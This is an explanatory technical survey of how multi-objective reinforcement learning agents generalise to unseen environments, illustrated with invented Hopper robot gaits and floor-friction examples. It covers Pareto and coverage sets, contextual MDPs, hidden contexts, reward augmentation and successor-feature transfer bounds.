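# Generalisation to unseen environments in multi-objective reinforcement learning

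## Trade-off policies and what counts as an unseen environment

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and, after each step, receives a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) gives several rewards per step, one for each objective the designers care about. These objectives usually conflict, so no single behaviour is best, and training aims for a set of behaviours that make different trade-offs. The agent may not keep this range of trade-offs when the environment changes. For example, a robot may learn a good range of compromises between speed and energy use on one floor and lose most of them on a more slippery one.

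### One robot, two rewards

A common test robot in this field is the Hopper, a simulated one-legged machine with a torso, a thigh, a shin, a foot and three motorised joints, which has to move forward without falling over. In the ordinary version of the task, the reward for each step is a single number. *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) gives it as 1.5 times the forward speed, plus 0.001 times a control-cost term, plus a bonus for not falling.

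What the robot learns depends on how its designers chose those multipliers. Felten, Alegre and colleagues (2023), in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related running robot whose designers fix the weights on velocity and energy in advance, and note that other weights can lead to very different optimal behaviour. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call the usual process semi-blind, because an engineer picks weights, looks at the result and picks again without ever seeing the full range of possible behaviour. Doubling the weight on an objective need not double how much of it one gets. Preferences can also change. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example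 of a robot that should hurry while energy is plentiful and move sparingly when energy runs short.

MORL keeps the objectives apart. (The published multi-objective Hopper has three, namely forward speed, torso height and energy cost, but two are enough here.) At each step the robot receives a reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ with one entry for speed and one for economy, where more economy means less energy spent. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value vector is the total it can expect to collect on each objective:

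$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,\mathbf{r}_{1} + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_{2} + \gamma^{2}\,\mathbf{r}_{3} + \cdots\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_{1}$ is the reward vector after the first step, $\mathbf{r}_{2}$ is the one after the second, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over many runs of the policy, and the starting state may vary randomly between runs. Suppose training produces five policies with the following invented values. The last three columns are used later in the section.

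| Policy | Speed | Economy | Utility, weights 0.9 / 0.1 | Utility, weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Utility, weights 0.1 / 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Jog | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Lope | 7 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Stumble | 6 | 5 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Creep | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 5.5 | 8.3 |

One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Lope dominates Stumble because it is both faster and more economical, so nobody needs Stumble. The value vectors of the policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of the vectors for Sprint, Jog, Lope and Creep. These four policies cannot be ranked without knowing what the user wants.

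Preference weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, supply that information. The usual way to apply them is a linear utility, the weighted sum $u = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi}$. With a weight of 0.9 on speed, Sprint has the highest utility, $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1$. Lope is best with equal weights, and Creep is best with 0.1 on speed. The best policy changes at speed weights of 0.625 and 0.375. Sprint, Lope and Creep therefore form a coverage set, which means that for any weights, the set contains a policy with the highest utility available.

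Jog belongs to the Pareto front, since none of the other policies beats it outright, but no weights make it the best choice, because its value vector lies in a dent between those of Sprint and Lope. A user with linear utility loses nothing if the agent forgets Jog. A user with some other kind of utility might, although Hayes and colleagues explain that mixing the other policies at random can make up for the loss. A robot that lopes on two runs out of three and sprints on the third averages 8 for speed and about 4.3 for economy, which beats Jog. Users may not accept a random choice, however, and Hayes and colleagues doubt that patients would want a doctor to pick their medicines that way. Patients also care about the one treatment they get, while a value vector is an average over many runs. With a non-linear utility, applying the utility to that average generally leads to a different set of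 best policies than averaging the utility of each run, whereas with linear utility the order makes no difference. Most of the algorithms in the collection of Felten and colleagues assume linear utility.

An agent can store its policies as a finite collection, from which the user's weights select one, or it can train a single neural network that takes the weights as an extra input alongside the robot's state, so that changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 shifts the behaviour smoothly. Hayes and colleagues describe a comparison by Abels and colleagues in which the single network worked best when preferences changed in real time. Its weakness is that it has to interpolate at weights it was not trained on. A stored collection has no policies between its entries unless the designers add them, as Xu and colleagues do by blending the parameters of neighbouring policies.

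### What can differ from one environment to the next

A value vector describes a policy in a particular environment. On a slippery floor, Sprint may fall after a few hops and drop from (10, 1) to (3, 1). If Lope only drops to (5, 5), it now dominates Sprint. A user who keeps the dial at 0.9 for speed and still gets Sprint has a utility of 2.8, when Lope would have given 5.0. The front has also changed. A low shuffle that was not on the front on dry ground may now belong there, and if training never produced that shuffle, no setting of the dial will select it.

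An environment's context is the set of parameters that distinguish it from others in its family. For the Hopper, these are the masses of the body parts, the damping of the joints and the friction of the floor. The context stays constant during an episode (one run from start to finish) but can change between episodes. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context. The Hopper's usual observations, for example, consist of joint positions and velocities and do not include friction. Teoh and colleagues call a family of multi-objective environments with shared states and actions a multi-objective contextual Markov decision process (MOC-MDP).

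*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the differences between environments by which part of the environment the context alters.

- **Starting state:** the robot begins an episode crouching, say, or already leaning forward.
- **Dynamics:** the same action has different consequences, because friction, gravity or body mass has changed.
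- **Observations:** a camera moves or colours change while the physics stays as it was.
- **Rewards:** the same behaviour earns a different score.

Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the rewards and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone. Much of this imbalance arises because it is easier to rearrange or repaint objects than to build a simulator with adjustable physics.

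Teoh and colleagues concentrate on changes in starting state or dynamics, which can reshape the Pareto front. They leave out observation changes because the underlying decision problem, and therefore the front, stays the same, although an agent that cannot interpret the new images may still fail to reach it. They also leave out reward changes, except in one maze task, arguing that an agent that learns to serve every weighting of its objectives is already learning to cope with changed rewards. This argument is convincing for new mixtures of existing objectives, but it does not cover objectives missing from the reward vector, such as when a robot trained without a noise objective is later required to be quiet.

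### Training across many environments

A specialist is an agent trained in one context, and a generalist is an agent trained across many. The usual way to train a generalist is domain randomisation. The experimenters fix a range for each environment parameter, such as 0.5 to 1.1 for floor friction. Before each episode, the training program sets each parameter to a value drawn from its range, usually uniformly at random. Kirk and colleagues explain that, for robots trained in simulation, a wider range makes it more likely that the real world resembles something in it. The procedure is the same in MORL, except that the agent collects reward vectors instead of single rewards.

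A zero-shot test puts a trained agent into a context that was absent from training. The definition that Kirk and colleagues use allows no training in the test environment and no data from it, but a policy with memory can still adjust within an episode. For example, a hopping robot whose foot starts to slide may shorten its next hops. Few-shot adaptation is a different and easier test, in which the agent is fine-tuned on a small amount of data from the new environment. Yang and colleagues use it when they move their agent to a new robot, with a limit of 1,000 training updates.

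### Three meanings of "unseen"

Researchers use "unseen" for three situations, and success in one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The mildest change is in the preference weights alone. The robot has trained with speed weights from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, and now a user asks for 0.5. The robot and floor are unchanged. Hayes and colleagues distinguish this from a change in dynamics, because only the user's preferences have changed, and those are not part of the decision problem.

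An unseen environment may also lie inside the training range, which makes the task interpolation. If friction varied between 0.5 and 1.1 in training, the agent probably never trained on a floor at 0.73, but it did train on floors with lower and higher friction. Interpolation is harder when parameters vary together in training. If the robot saw slippery floors only with a light torso, and heavy torsos only on floors with good grip, then a heavy torso on a slippery floor is a new combination of familiar values. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation.

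Finally, the environment may lie outside the range altogether, which makes the test one of extrapolation. A friction of 0.3 would do it.

An older experiment with a single reward shows how much the last distinction can matter. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) used three versions of the Hopper. The default version had fixed parameters, with friction at 0.8. The random version varied friction between 0.5 and 1.1, along with the robot's power and density. The extreme version drew friction from 0.2 to 0.5 or from 1.1 to 1.4, and likewise drew power and density from either side of their ranges in the random version. An episode was a success if the robot covered 20 metres. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, succeeded in 85.5% of episodes when trained and tested on the default version, and in 39.7% when trained and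 tested on the random version. The extrapolation score was 10.4%.

That last figure is the geometric mean of three tests, and in two of them the agents had trained only on the default robot. It therefore combines results from agents tested outside their training range with results from agents that never trained on a range. The Hopper was also a hard case. Averaged over all six tasks, the same algorithm scored 78.2% on default, 70.6% on interpolation and 48.4% on extrapolation. Still, scores fell in that order in the individual tasks as well as in the average, so a report of "good generalisation" is hard to interpret unless it states where the test settings lay relative to the training settings.

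In MORL, the meanings of "unseen" can combine, since a user may ask for an unpractised weighting on an unfamiliar floor. Yang and colleagues reasonably expect new tasks to be harder than new preferences, because the agent never observed the new dynamics in training, but that reasoning doesn't show how much harder. Most test settings in the benchmark by Teoh and colleagues are at the edges of the training range, so they test unusual conditions more than conditions outside the range. The clear exception is one stage of the video game Super Mario Bros., which the experimenters kept out of training.

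### How the question arose

Reinforcement learning researchers long tested agents in the same environment where they had trained them, whereas supervised learning normally uses a separate test set, as Kirk and colleagues point out. Packer and colleagues, among others, tested agents in environments that differed from the training ones, but still with a single reward. MORL researchers used several rewards but, according to Teoh and colleagues, concentrated on static environments. Among the partial exceptions is a 2019 method by Abdelfattah and colleagues, mentioned by Hayes and colleagues, that builds a set of trade-off policies and adapts it when the dynamics shift. This method relearns quickly after the shift, so it falls outside zero-shot testing.

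Felten and colleagues released more than 20 multi-objective environments and more than ten ready-made algorithms, which provided the software for studying MORL and generalisation together. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew adapted several of those environments so that their physics or layout could vary, added new ones, and ran existing algorithms on them under domain randomisation. They presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and describe it as, to their knowledge, the first systematic study of generalisation in MORL. The field has made little progress since. In November 2026 Yang and colleagues still described existing MORL methods as typically limited to particular tasks or objectives, with no way to transfer learned trade-offs to unseen ones.

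## When good policies for every environment can exist

A robot can run on floors with good grip and slow down on slippery ones only if it can tell the two apart. If it can't, there may be no policy that is right for both floors, however long the robot trains. Agents with a single reward face the same limit, but with several objectives the right policy also depends on how the user weights them.

### Two formal goals

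Teoh and colleagues write a MOC-MDP as a tuple with five parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \gamma, \mathcal{M} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of contexts, $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the states and actions shared by all the environments, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The function $\mathcal{M}$ maps each context $c$ to a multi-objective environment with its own transition probabilities, reward vectors and distribution of starting states. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor introduced the original, single-reward definition in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) with websites in mind. There, the context could be a visitor's age or device, which stays fixed during a visit and affects how the visitor responds to pages and advertisements. *BEAVER* (2025), a later MORL benchmark, uses the multi-objective definition unchanged.

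Suppose a robot has two gaits, Fast and Slow, and meets two kinds of floor equally often. In this invented example, each value vector lists speed first and economy second, and the utilities weight the two equally.

| Policy | Grippy floor | Slippery floor | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 4), utility 7 | (0, 0), utility 0 | 3.5 |
| Slow | (4, 8), utility 6 | (4, 6), utility 5 | 5.5 |
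| Switch (Fast on grip, Slow otherwise) | (10, 4), utility 7 | (4, 6), utility 5 | 6 |

A robot can use Switch only if it knows from the start which floor it is on. A robot that has no memory and can't see the floor has to choose Fast or Slow, and Slow is the better of the two.

For agents that aim at the whole Pareto front, Teoh and colleagues define the goal as a global Pareto set, which pools the Pareto sets of all the contexts:

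$$\mathcal{PS}_{\mathcal{C}} = \bigcup_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathcal{PS}_{c}(\Pi)$$

$\Pi$ is the set of all available policies, and $\mathcal{PS}_{c}(\Pi)$ contains those that no other policy dominates in context $c$. A policy therefore belongs to the global set if it is undominated in at least one context. Fast and Slow both belong, since neither dominates the other on the grippy floor. Fast's collapse on the slippery floor doesn't exclude it.

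For agents that work from preference weights, the goal is a generalised coverage set. For every weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, this set must contain a policy $\pi$ with the highest average utility over contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[v_{c,\mathbf{w}}^{\pi}\big] = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[v_{c,\mathbf{w}}^{\pi'}\big]$$

The distribution $p(c)$ gives the probability of each context, and $v_{c,\mathbf{w}}^{\pi}$ is the policy's utility in context $c$. When the robot can't identify the floor, Fast has an average utility of $2 + 3w$ and Slow has $7 - 3w$, where $w$ is the speed weight. The robot therefore does best on average with Slow for speed weights up to 5/6 and with Fast above that.

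Both goals lead to the same two gaits here. A global Pareto set does not indicate which policy suits the current floor, whereas a generalised coverage set gives one policy per weighting, which the user can select without knowing the context. However, a user with equal weights then gets Slow on the grippy floor, where Fast would have been better. Unlike the global Pareto set, the policy given for each weighting also depends on $p(c)$. If only one floor in ten were slippery, Fast would average 6.3 and Slow 5.9, so the same user should get Fast.

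### When the agent can see the context

If the agent can observe the context $c$, its designers can append it to the state, so that the agent sees $(s, c)$ instead of $s$. A single transition function then covers the whole family, because the physics it applies can depend on $c$. The MOC-MDP becomes one larger environment, in which the context is a part of the state that never changes during an episode. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Irpan and Song, 2019) describes the same step for single rewards. A policy in the larger environment can choose its actions based on the context, as Switch does. When the agent can observe the floor, Switch is the best policy for speed weights above 0.4, and Slow is the best below that.

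Teoh and colleagues state that both of their goals then correspond directly to the ordinary Pareto set and coverage set of the larger environment. This is right for the coverage set, at least with linear utility, but the floor example is a counterexample for the global Pareto set. Two gaits and two floors make four possible policies. All of them belong to the global Pareto set, because neither gait dominates the other on the grippy floor and a policy only has to be undominated on one floor. This includes the perverse policy of going slow on the grippy floor and fast on the slippery one. In the larger environment, where values are averages over both floors, that policy is worth (2, 4) and always going fast is worth (5, 2). Switch, worth (7, 5), dominates both, so only Switch and Slow are undominated. With a visible context, the global Pareto set therefore contains every policy that a user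 could need, but also some that nobody should want.

Kirk and colleagues point out that experimenters can often reveal the context to a robot in simulation, but that the robot won't have it in the real world, so a policy that relies on it may be of little use. In medicine, if each patient is a context, the agent sees only part of it, because it has the patient's history but can't see in advance how the patient will react to a drug. Hallak and colleagues thought that putting the context into the state would make the model worse at generalising, because the enlarged environment consists of separate pieces, one per context, with no transitions between them.

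A visible context helps only if the agent can interpret it. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. A hand-drawn map shows exactly where they are, so nothing is hidden. But the robot learned to read maps in a limited number of zoos and will misread some new ones. It could instead peek through the windows of every enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo. Following the map is always better in the training zoos, but peeking is better in new zoos if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps. Ghosh and colleagues call such a family of environments implicitly partially observed, because the agent's uncertainty about how new contexts work has the same effect as missing information. A robot trained only with floor friction between 0.5 and 1.1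 would be in a similar position if it got a friction reading of 0.3.

### When the context is hidden

Irpan and Song note that changing gravity changes a robot's acceleration, which can't be determined from a single reading of its joint positions and velocities. A policy given only the current reading must therefore respond to it in the same way under low and high gravity, even where the best actions differ. Some policy still performs best on average across all the gravities, but it may not be the best one for each of them.

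An agent can use its history to infer which environment it is in. A robot, for example, can remember its recent states and actions and compare what it did with what happened. Formally, the agent faces a partially observable problem and needs a belief $p(c \mid \mathcal{H})$, the probability of each context $c$ given the history $\mathcal{H}$ so far. Teoh and colleagues include rewards in this history, as well as states and actions.

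Suppose that each slow hop slips with probability 0.1 on the grippy floor and 0.7 on the slippery one, and that the robot initially considers the two floors equally likely. After one firm hop, Bayes' rule puts the probability of a slippery floor at 25%, and after two firm hops at 10%. If the first hop slips, the probability rises to 87.5%. Let the belief $b$ be the robot's current probability that the floor is slippery, and assume that returns over the rest of the episode are proportional to those in the table. With equal weights, Fast is worth $7(1-b)$ and Slow is worth $6(1-b) + 5b$. Fast is therefore better only when $b$ is below 1/6, so the robot should speed up after the second firm hop.

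A user with a speed weight of 0.9 has a threshold of about 0.54, and that user's robot should run from the start. Both users' robots can reach the same estimate of the floor from the same hops, but they should act on that estimate differently. An agent that serves many weightings therefore needs both a good estimate of the floor and a good rule for acting under uncertainty at each weighting.

Hallak and colleagues compare a learning agent with one that knows the context from the first step, and observe that the learner loses some reward in each new episode until it has identified the context. Its total shortfall therefore keeps growing in proportion to the number of episodes, even if it has learned everything about the family of environments. This loss can be small. If the robot always spent the first tenth of an episode going slow before it knew the floor, its average would only fall from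 6 to 5.95. But if the robot could identify the floor only by running, and could not get up after a fall, memory would be useless to it, because the episode would be over by the time it knew that the floor was slippery.

Experimental evidence supports the value of memory, though with a single reward. Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess the label for a picture of a piece of clothing until it was right, with a penalty for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give one answer per picture, so on unfamiliar pictures it often repeated a wrong answer at every step. A variant that ruled out failed guesses did equally well in training and better on the test pictures. More generally, they show that the best policy under this kind of uncertainty usually needs memory, and that the best policy without memory may have to act at random. They also prove that the best policy may take actions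 that are inferior in every environment the agent could be in.

Because of that last result, the global Pareto set can exclude policies that a generalised coverage set needs. For example, the memoryless robot could have a third gait, Tread, worth (9.6, 4) on the grippy floor and (4, 5.6) on the slippery one. Fast dominates Tread on the first floor and Slow dominates it on the second, so Tread is outside the global Pareto set. Yet with equal weights Tread averages 5.8, which beats Slow's 5.5, so a generalised coverage set has to include Tread or a policy as good. When the agent can't identify its context, the generalised coverage set is therefore the more sensible goal.

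An agent does not always need to infer a hidden parameter to act well. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) separates the information an agent needs to identify its context from the information it needs to act nearly as well as possible, and the second can be much smaller. For speed weights below 0.4, Slow is the best gait on both floors, so knowing the floor has no value. The value of knowing it is 0.5 with equal weights and about 2.2 with a speed weight of 5/6. Averaging over weights would hide this variation.

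The current state may also reveal the context. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) placed an agent on a grid with a hidden wind that differed between episodes. An agent that drifts downwind ends up in places that reveal the wind, even to a policy without memory. They measured how much knowing the wind would improve a prediction of the next step. The improvement was 0.871 when all interior positions counted equally and the position itself gave no clue. It was 0.077 at the positions the agent actually visited, after allowing for what those positions revealed, but rose to 0.723 when they moved the agent to a random position every two steps. In another grid, where actions failed with a hidden probability, the improvement was only 0.062 even on the first measure, because different failure rates produce similar next steps. The agents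 acted at random and learned no policies, so these numbers measure prediction and may not carry over to reward. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a benchmark requires much inference just because its physics vary.

### Unchanged Pareto optimality

Irpan and Song proposed that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment, which they called the principle of unchanged optimality. Supervised learning meets this condition automatically, since the correct label of a photograph is never both "dog" and "cat". In reinforcement learning, the condition fails when the best action depends on a parameter that varies between environments and that the policy cannot observe, such as gravity. The policy that is best on the training environments may then differ from the one the designers want, and the benchmark becomes more like a test of memorisation.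 Designers can fix this by giving the policy either the parameter itself or a history from which to infer it.

The multi-objective version by Teoh and colleagues replaces "optimal" with "Pareto optimal". There should be a policy $\pi^{*}$ that no other policy dominates in any context:

$$\exists\, \pi^{*} \in \Pi \quad \forall c \in \mathcal{C}: \quad \pi^{*} \in \mathcal{PS}_{c}(\Pi)$$

Teoh and colleagues designed their benchmark to follow the principle. For example, they added the previous two steps to the simulated robots' observations.

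As written, the condition is too easy to meet. Slow meets it in the floor example, because nothing dominates Slow on either floor. The condition therefore holds even for the robot that can't see the floor and has no memory, although that robot can't combine (10, 4) on the grippy floor with (4, 6) on the slippery one. The condition also holds whenever one policy scores strictly higher than all others on some objective in every context, since no other policy can then dominate it. For example, if a robot's economy score is minus the energy it uses, never powering its motors gives it the best possible economy on any floor and in any gravity. This policy is Pareto optimal everywhere and needs no information about the environment, but it is useless.

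A more demanding condition would apply to each weighting separately:

$$\forall \mathbf{w} \quad \exists\, \pi \in \Pi \quad \forall c \in \mathcal{C}: \quad v_{c,\mathbf{w}}^{\pi} = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} v_{c,\mathbf{w}}^{\pi'}$$

In the floor example, the condition holds when the robot can see the floor. When the robot can't see the floor and has no memory, the condition fails for every speed weight above 0.4. With linear utility, the condition covers only the parts of each Pareto front that are optimal for some weighting.

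Teoh and colleagues also argue that no agent can match the best front in every context if a benchmark violates the principle. This is true of an agent with one policy, but a MORL agent has a set of policies, which can include different ones for different contexts. For example, a self-driving car with no memory might be unable to tell whether it is in a country where people drive on the left or on the right. Keeping left and keeping right are each terrible policies in one of the countries, so no policy is Pareto optimal in both and the principle fails. A set with both policies still contains the best one for each country, so an evaluator who looks at the set's best results in each country would find nothing missing. However, a passenger who had to choose between the two policies without knowing the country could easily choose the wrong one.

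### Utility of the average or average utility

The calculations so far use linear utility. With a non-linear utility function $u$, the order of scoring and averaging matters. If $\mathbf{G}^{\pi}$ is the discounted total of the reward vectors in one episode, the two criteria are:

$$\text{utility of the average return: } u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}^{\pi}]\big) \qquad\qquad \text{average utility of the return: } \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G}^{\pi})\big]$$

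MORL researchers call the two criteria scalarised expected return (SER) and expected scalarised return (ESR). In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) illustrate SER with a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power use and speed. ESR suits one-off cases, such as a patient's treatment. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which the two criteria rank two policies in opposite orders. The utility is the product of two objectives, and one policy averages 50% more than the other on both, so it is better under SER. But in every episode that policy scores zero on one of the objectives, so its utility is always zero and the other policy is better under ESR.

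Mertens and colleagues also tested the criteria on a simulated monthly rota for three workers who handle toxic substances. When the criterion was the average utility of each month, the agent rotated the workers so that all three stayed close to the monthly limit. When it was the utility of the long-run average, the agent mostly protected the two more experienced workers at the expense of the third. Mertens and colleagues used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and ran each algorithm only three times, so the criteria may not account for the whole difference.

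A family of environments adds a further average over contexts, which the generalised coverage set takes last, after applying the utility. Suppose that a user's utility is the lower of speed and economy. Switch and Slow then both score 4 on each floor, so they are equally good. If the designers instead treat the family as one larger environment and use the utility of the average return, they average the vectors over both floors first. Switch then averages (7, 5), with a utility of 5, and Slow averages (4, 7), with a utility of 4, so Switch is better. The coverage set therefore matches the larger environment for linear utility and for the average utility of the return, but it may not match for the utility of the average return.

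### Rewards after deployment

When utility is non-linear, the best action can also depend on the rewards the agent has already collected in the episode, which matters for agents that leave their training environment. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a two-step example. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. On the second step, the agent chooses between the same two rewards. Its utility is the lower of the two totals, and policies are judged by their average utility across episodes. An agent that remembers the first reward picks the other one and always ends with (4, 4), for a utility of 4. An agent that sees only the current state picks the same reward again half the time, ending with (8, 0) or (0, 8) and a utility of 0,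 so its average utility is 2.

MORL designers usually handle this by adding the running total of rewards to the state, which gives an augmented state:

$$s_{t}^{A} = \Big(s_{t},\ \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{i}\,\mathbf{r}_{i}\Big)$$

In April 2026 Vamplew and Foale pointed out that a policy that takes the running total as an input needs a source of rewards for as long as the agent is in use, even after all learning has stopped. Earlier work had missed this practical implication. An ordinary single-reward agent with a fixed policy needs no rewards after training if its environment stays the same. Vamplew and Foale support their claim with logical argument and worked examples, not experiments, and the reasoning looks sound.

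Not every agent needs to keep a running total of its past rewards. With linear utility, which most of the algorithms collected by Felten and colleagues assume, past rewards add the same constant to the utility of every option, so they don't affect the choice of action. Even with non-linear utility, the total is redundant if it is always the same whenever the agent reaches a given state. This happens in fully deterministic environments and in environments that give rewards only on the final step, though some algorithms that learn values still use the total to select actions in deterministic environments. *AETDICE* (2026), which presents a method for learning non-linear trade-offs from recorded data, narrows the total to the objectives that enter the utility non-linearly. For example, if a robot's utility is linear in speed but drops sharply once its noise passes a limit, the robot has to keep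 track of past noise but not past speed.

For the agents that remain, the difficulty depends on where they work. A game or an online trading system can keep supplying rewards at no extra cost, but this is harder for physical robots. Vamplew and Foale cite robots that learned to fold clothes and open doors in laboratories where thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers were used only to calculate the reward. A single-reward robot can work without that equipment after training, but a robot with an augmented state would still need it and could no longer act reliably if a reward sensor failed, even with its other sensors intact. Robots trained in simulation have a similar problem, since the simulator may calculate rewards from internal variables that nobody can measure on a real machine.

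The suggested remedy is a reward model, which learns from training data to estimate the reward vector for each transition. The policy should also train with this model, rather than switch to it only after training. In the two-step example, the model can only learn that the first step gives (2, 2) on average. An agent trained with true rewards has never encountered a running total of (2, 2), and any policy that relies on the estimate will still guess wrong half the time and average 2. If an alternative route always gives (3, 3), an agent with true rewards should ignore it because it can get 4, but an agent that will have only estimates should take it because 3 is better than 2.

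The requirement becomes harder to meet in a new environment. A hidden context can remove the exemption for deterministic environments. Even if each floor is predictable, a robot will have used more energy to reach the same spot on one floor than on the other, so its position no longer determines its running total. A reward model may also be wrong there. If the context changes the rewards, a model trained in the old contexts will keep predicting the old ones. If the context changes only the physics, the model may still work, provided that the reward depends on things the robot can observe, but it will have to predict rewards for transitions unlike those it was trained on. Without rewards, the robot would also lose evidence about its context. An experimenter who tests such an agent in an unseen simulated environment therefore has to decide whether to let it see the rewards. If the simulator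 keeps supplying them, a good score is weak evidence of how the agent would do in a place without reward sensors.

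## What theory guarantees when rewards change and when dynamics change

Even if a good policy exists for every environment, a trained agent has only the policies it learned. How well they work in a new environment depends on what has changed. In the earlier Hopper example, Lope had the value vector (7, 6) for speed and economy. If the user's weights change, the robot still hops as before, so the vector stays the same and only its utility needs recalculating. If the floor changes, the vector may be wrong, and the robot can't correct it without some knowledge of the new floor. Theorists have strong results for changes in rewards, such as new weights, but much weaker ones for changes in dynamics, such as a new floor.

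### When only the weights change

A stored policy's new utility is the dot product of the new weights and the policy's value vector. If the user moves the speed weight to 0.7, Sprint has a utility of 7.3, Lope 6.7 and Creep 4.1, so the agent can switch to Sprint without taking any steps in the environment.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, built a transfer method on this fact. Their tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. The reward at each step is a weighted sum of features, such as which kind of object the agent has just picked up, and each task has its own weights. In MORL, the entries of the reward vector play the part of the features. For every policy $\pi$, the agent learns successor features, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state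 $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,\mathbf{r}_{1} + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_{2} + \gamma^{2}\,\mathbf{r}_{3} + \cdots \,\big|\, s, a\,\big], \qquad Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The weights $\mathbf{w}$ appear only in the second equation, where $Q^{\pi}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the value of that action for a user with those weights. The dynamics affect this value only through $\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi}$. So the agent can keep its successor features and recalculate the product when the weights change, but it has to learn the successor features again when the dynamics change.

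The agent could now pick the best stored policy and follow it to the end. Generalised policy improvement, the other half of the method, reconsiders the choice at every step. For each available action, the agent works out the value of taking that action and then following each stored policy, and it takes the action with the highest value found:

$$\pi'(s) \in \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{i}\ \mathbf{w}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\psi}^{\pi_{i}}(s,a)$$

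This can produce behaviour that differs from every stored policy. For example, the robot might face a course with two stretches. On the first, running earns (4, 0) for speed and economy and walking earns (0, 2). On the second, running earns (2, 0) and walking earns (0, 4). The robot has learned to run all the way, for a total of (6, 0), and to walk all the way, for (0, 6). With equal weights, both are worth 3. At the start, the robot calculates that running now and walking afterwards is worth 4, which beats every other option, so it runs. It then walks the second stretch and ends with (4, 4), although it never practised switching from running to walking.

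Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as every stored policy in every state, if the stored values are exact. In practice, neural networks only estimate these values. If the estimates are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the new policy can be worse than the best stored policy by up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 0.1, that difference could be 20 points on a scale where the maximum is 100.

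A second theorem compares the new policy with the best one for the new weights. If the agent has learned optimal policies for weights $\mathbf{w}_{1}, \mathbf{w}_{2}, \ldots$, then its loss at weights $\mathbf{w}$ is limited by the distance to the nearest of them:

$$Q^{*}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) - Q^{\pi'}_{\mathbf{w}}(s,a) \ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_{j}\lVert \mathbf{w}-\mathbf{w}_{j}\rVert + \epsilon\Big)$$

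Here $Q^{*}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the best possible value and $\phi_{\max}$ is the maximum length of the reward vector. Suppose there are two rewards between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the user wants equal weights, and the nearest trained weights are 0.6 and 0.4. With exact values, the bound is 40 points out of 100. A more direct calculation gives half that. The weighted reward differs by at most 0.1 per step, so no policy's utility can change by more than 10, and a policy that was best at the old weights is at most 20 worse than the new best. Even with this tighter bound, guaranteeing a loss of at most one point would take about 100 evenly spaced weightings.

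### Covering every weighting

Distance is a crude guide, because one policy is often best over a wide range of weights. Sprint, for example, is the best of the Hopper's policies for every speed weight above 0.625. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, show that learning successor features for every weighting of the features is the same problem as MORL with linear utility. They also prove that if the stored policies form a coverage set, which can be small, generalised policy improvement is optimal for every linear weighting without further experience.

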